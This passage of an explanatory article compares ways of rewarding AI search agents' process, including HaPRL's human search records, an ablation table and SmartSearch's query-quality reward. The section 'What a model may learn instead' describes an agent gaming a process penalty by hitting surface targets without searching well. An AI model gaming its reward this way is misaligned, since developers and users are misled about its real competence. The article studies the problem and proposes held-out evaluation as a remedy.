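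Early process rewards also made later training on results more productive. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen model trained on 400 questions with either HaPRL or a results-only reward, then on 600 more with the results-only reward. Over three repetitions, the second stage added an average of 5.8 points after HaPRL and 0.9 after results-only training. An agent that already searches sensibly gets more of its right answers by finding the evidence, so rewarding right answers reinforces good searching more often.

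The evidence that rewarding results makes search worse is weaker. On the hardest test set, training on results raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the judged quality of the searches that led to correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. These percentages are consistent with a set of 106 questions, which would mean that correct answers rose only from seven to nine. Averaged over all six test sets, search quality barely changed.

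### How much the human record adds

Chen and colleagues tested what the judge gained from the human record by replacing it with cheaper references, again using the smaller Qwen model.

| Reference for the process reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (results only) | 34.0% |
| A fixed bonus for each new region enlarged | 35.7% |
| The judge's five criteria, without a record | 36.4% |
| The place where the annotator found the evidence | 38.6% |
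| A search path written by a model that knew the answer | 39.9% |
| The full human record | 44.3% |
| The human record of a different question | 28.6% |

The content of the records mattered. In the last row, pairing each question with the wrong record made the agent worse than one trained on results alone. By contrast, when Kwon and colleagues shuffled or reversed the scores of attempts in a prompt, models did about as well as before.

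Using a path written by a model gave more than half of the gain with no human labour. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.4 points to the dead ends in human records. A model that already knows the answer writes a path straight to it, and an agent that checks two plausible places first looks inefficient next to that path. A person's record contains such detours, so the judge can tell reasonable exploration from aimless repetition. This explanation is plausible, but to confirm it they would have to delete the detours from the human records and see whether the advantage disappears.

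*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) uses no records of human search at all. It trains an agent to answer factual questions with a search engine, rewarding it for the quality of each query. In one example, the agent needs the birth date of the actor Kevin McCarthy but leaves the word "actor" out of its query. It finds a politician with the same name and does not recover from the mistake.

A query counts as good if it passes two checks. First, a simple rule rejects the query if too many of the documents it returns have already appeared. Then a judging model, which is given the correct answer to the user's question, decides whether the query was necessary and whether the results contained what the agent was looking for. The final reward starts at 1 for a correct answer and falls slightly for each poor query, or starts at 0 for a wrong answer and rises slightly for each good query, within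 fixed limits. An agent can therefore earn some reward for sensible searches even when its answer is wrong, which is impossible under HaPRL.

SmartSearch answered 37.5% of questions exactly right across four test sets, compared with 24.5% for the best rival trained on results and 30.1% for the best rival with process rewards. The gap was smaller against a version that had the same early training but finished with a reward for results, which reached 34.8%. Filtering the early examples helped about as much as changing the final reward. A model trained only on example searches in which every query was good reached 31.7%, against 28.7% for one trained on all the examples with correct answers, although the filtered model saw only 60% as many examples.

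Rewards without human records may be good enough for a developer who wants an agent that finds things, and they are much easier to extend to new tasks. But they define good search by the designer's rules, which people break. Someone who opens the same kettle's page three times before paying is redundant by SmartSearch's standard but is shopping quite normally. HaPRL used a person's search as the yardstick, and its agents became better searchers. It doesn't settle whether human records make an agent search like a person, because Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and judged quality but not resemblance to people.

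### What a model may learn instead

A shopping agent could satisfy a process penalty without learning how people search. For example, a developer might find that people open four product pages on average and return to one, and add both habits to the penalty. An agent could meet both targets by opening any four pages and reopening any one, and still fail to notice that the cheapest kettle has no guarantee. The results on unmeasured features suggest that this is a risk for at least some models.

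The remedy is to judge the agent on some features, and some whole tasks, that were kept out of training. Rmus and colleagues propose continually generating new tasks so that models can't adapt to a fixed set. They also suggest training on many tasks at once to capture what human behaviour has in common across them. Centaur is the closest to such a model so far, and it matched people better on the unmeasured features than two of the five models given process-level training.

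The records also come from a limited range of people. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 still has a strong bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and Whalen reports that they plan to quadruple the training data and draw on a wider range of participants. Rmus and colleagues studied people from a single online pool. A single annotator produced every trace used for HaPRL. That is acceptable for teaching an agent to find a sign in a photograph, but one person's way of comparing kettles would be a poor guide to how other people compare them.

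More varied records wouldn't be enough for an agent that serves one user. Psych-101 includes little information about its participants, though Binz and colleagues hope to add details such as age, personality and income so that a model can learn how people differ. Without those details, a model can adjust to a user only by observing their choices. With a new user, it starts by copying the habits and mistakes of the people in its training data. In the basket game, for example, a model trained to copy people would learn to start in the highlighted row too often.
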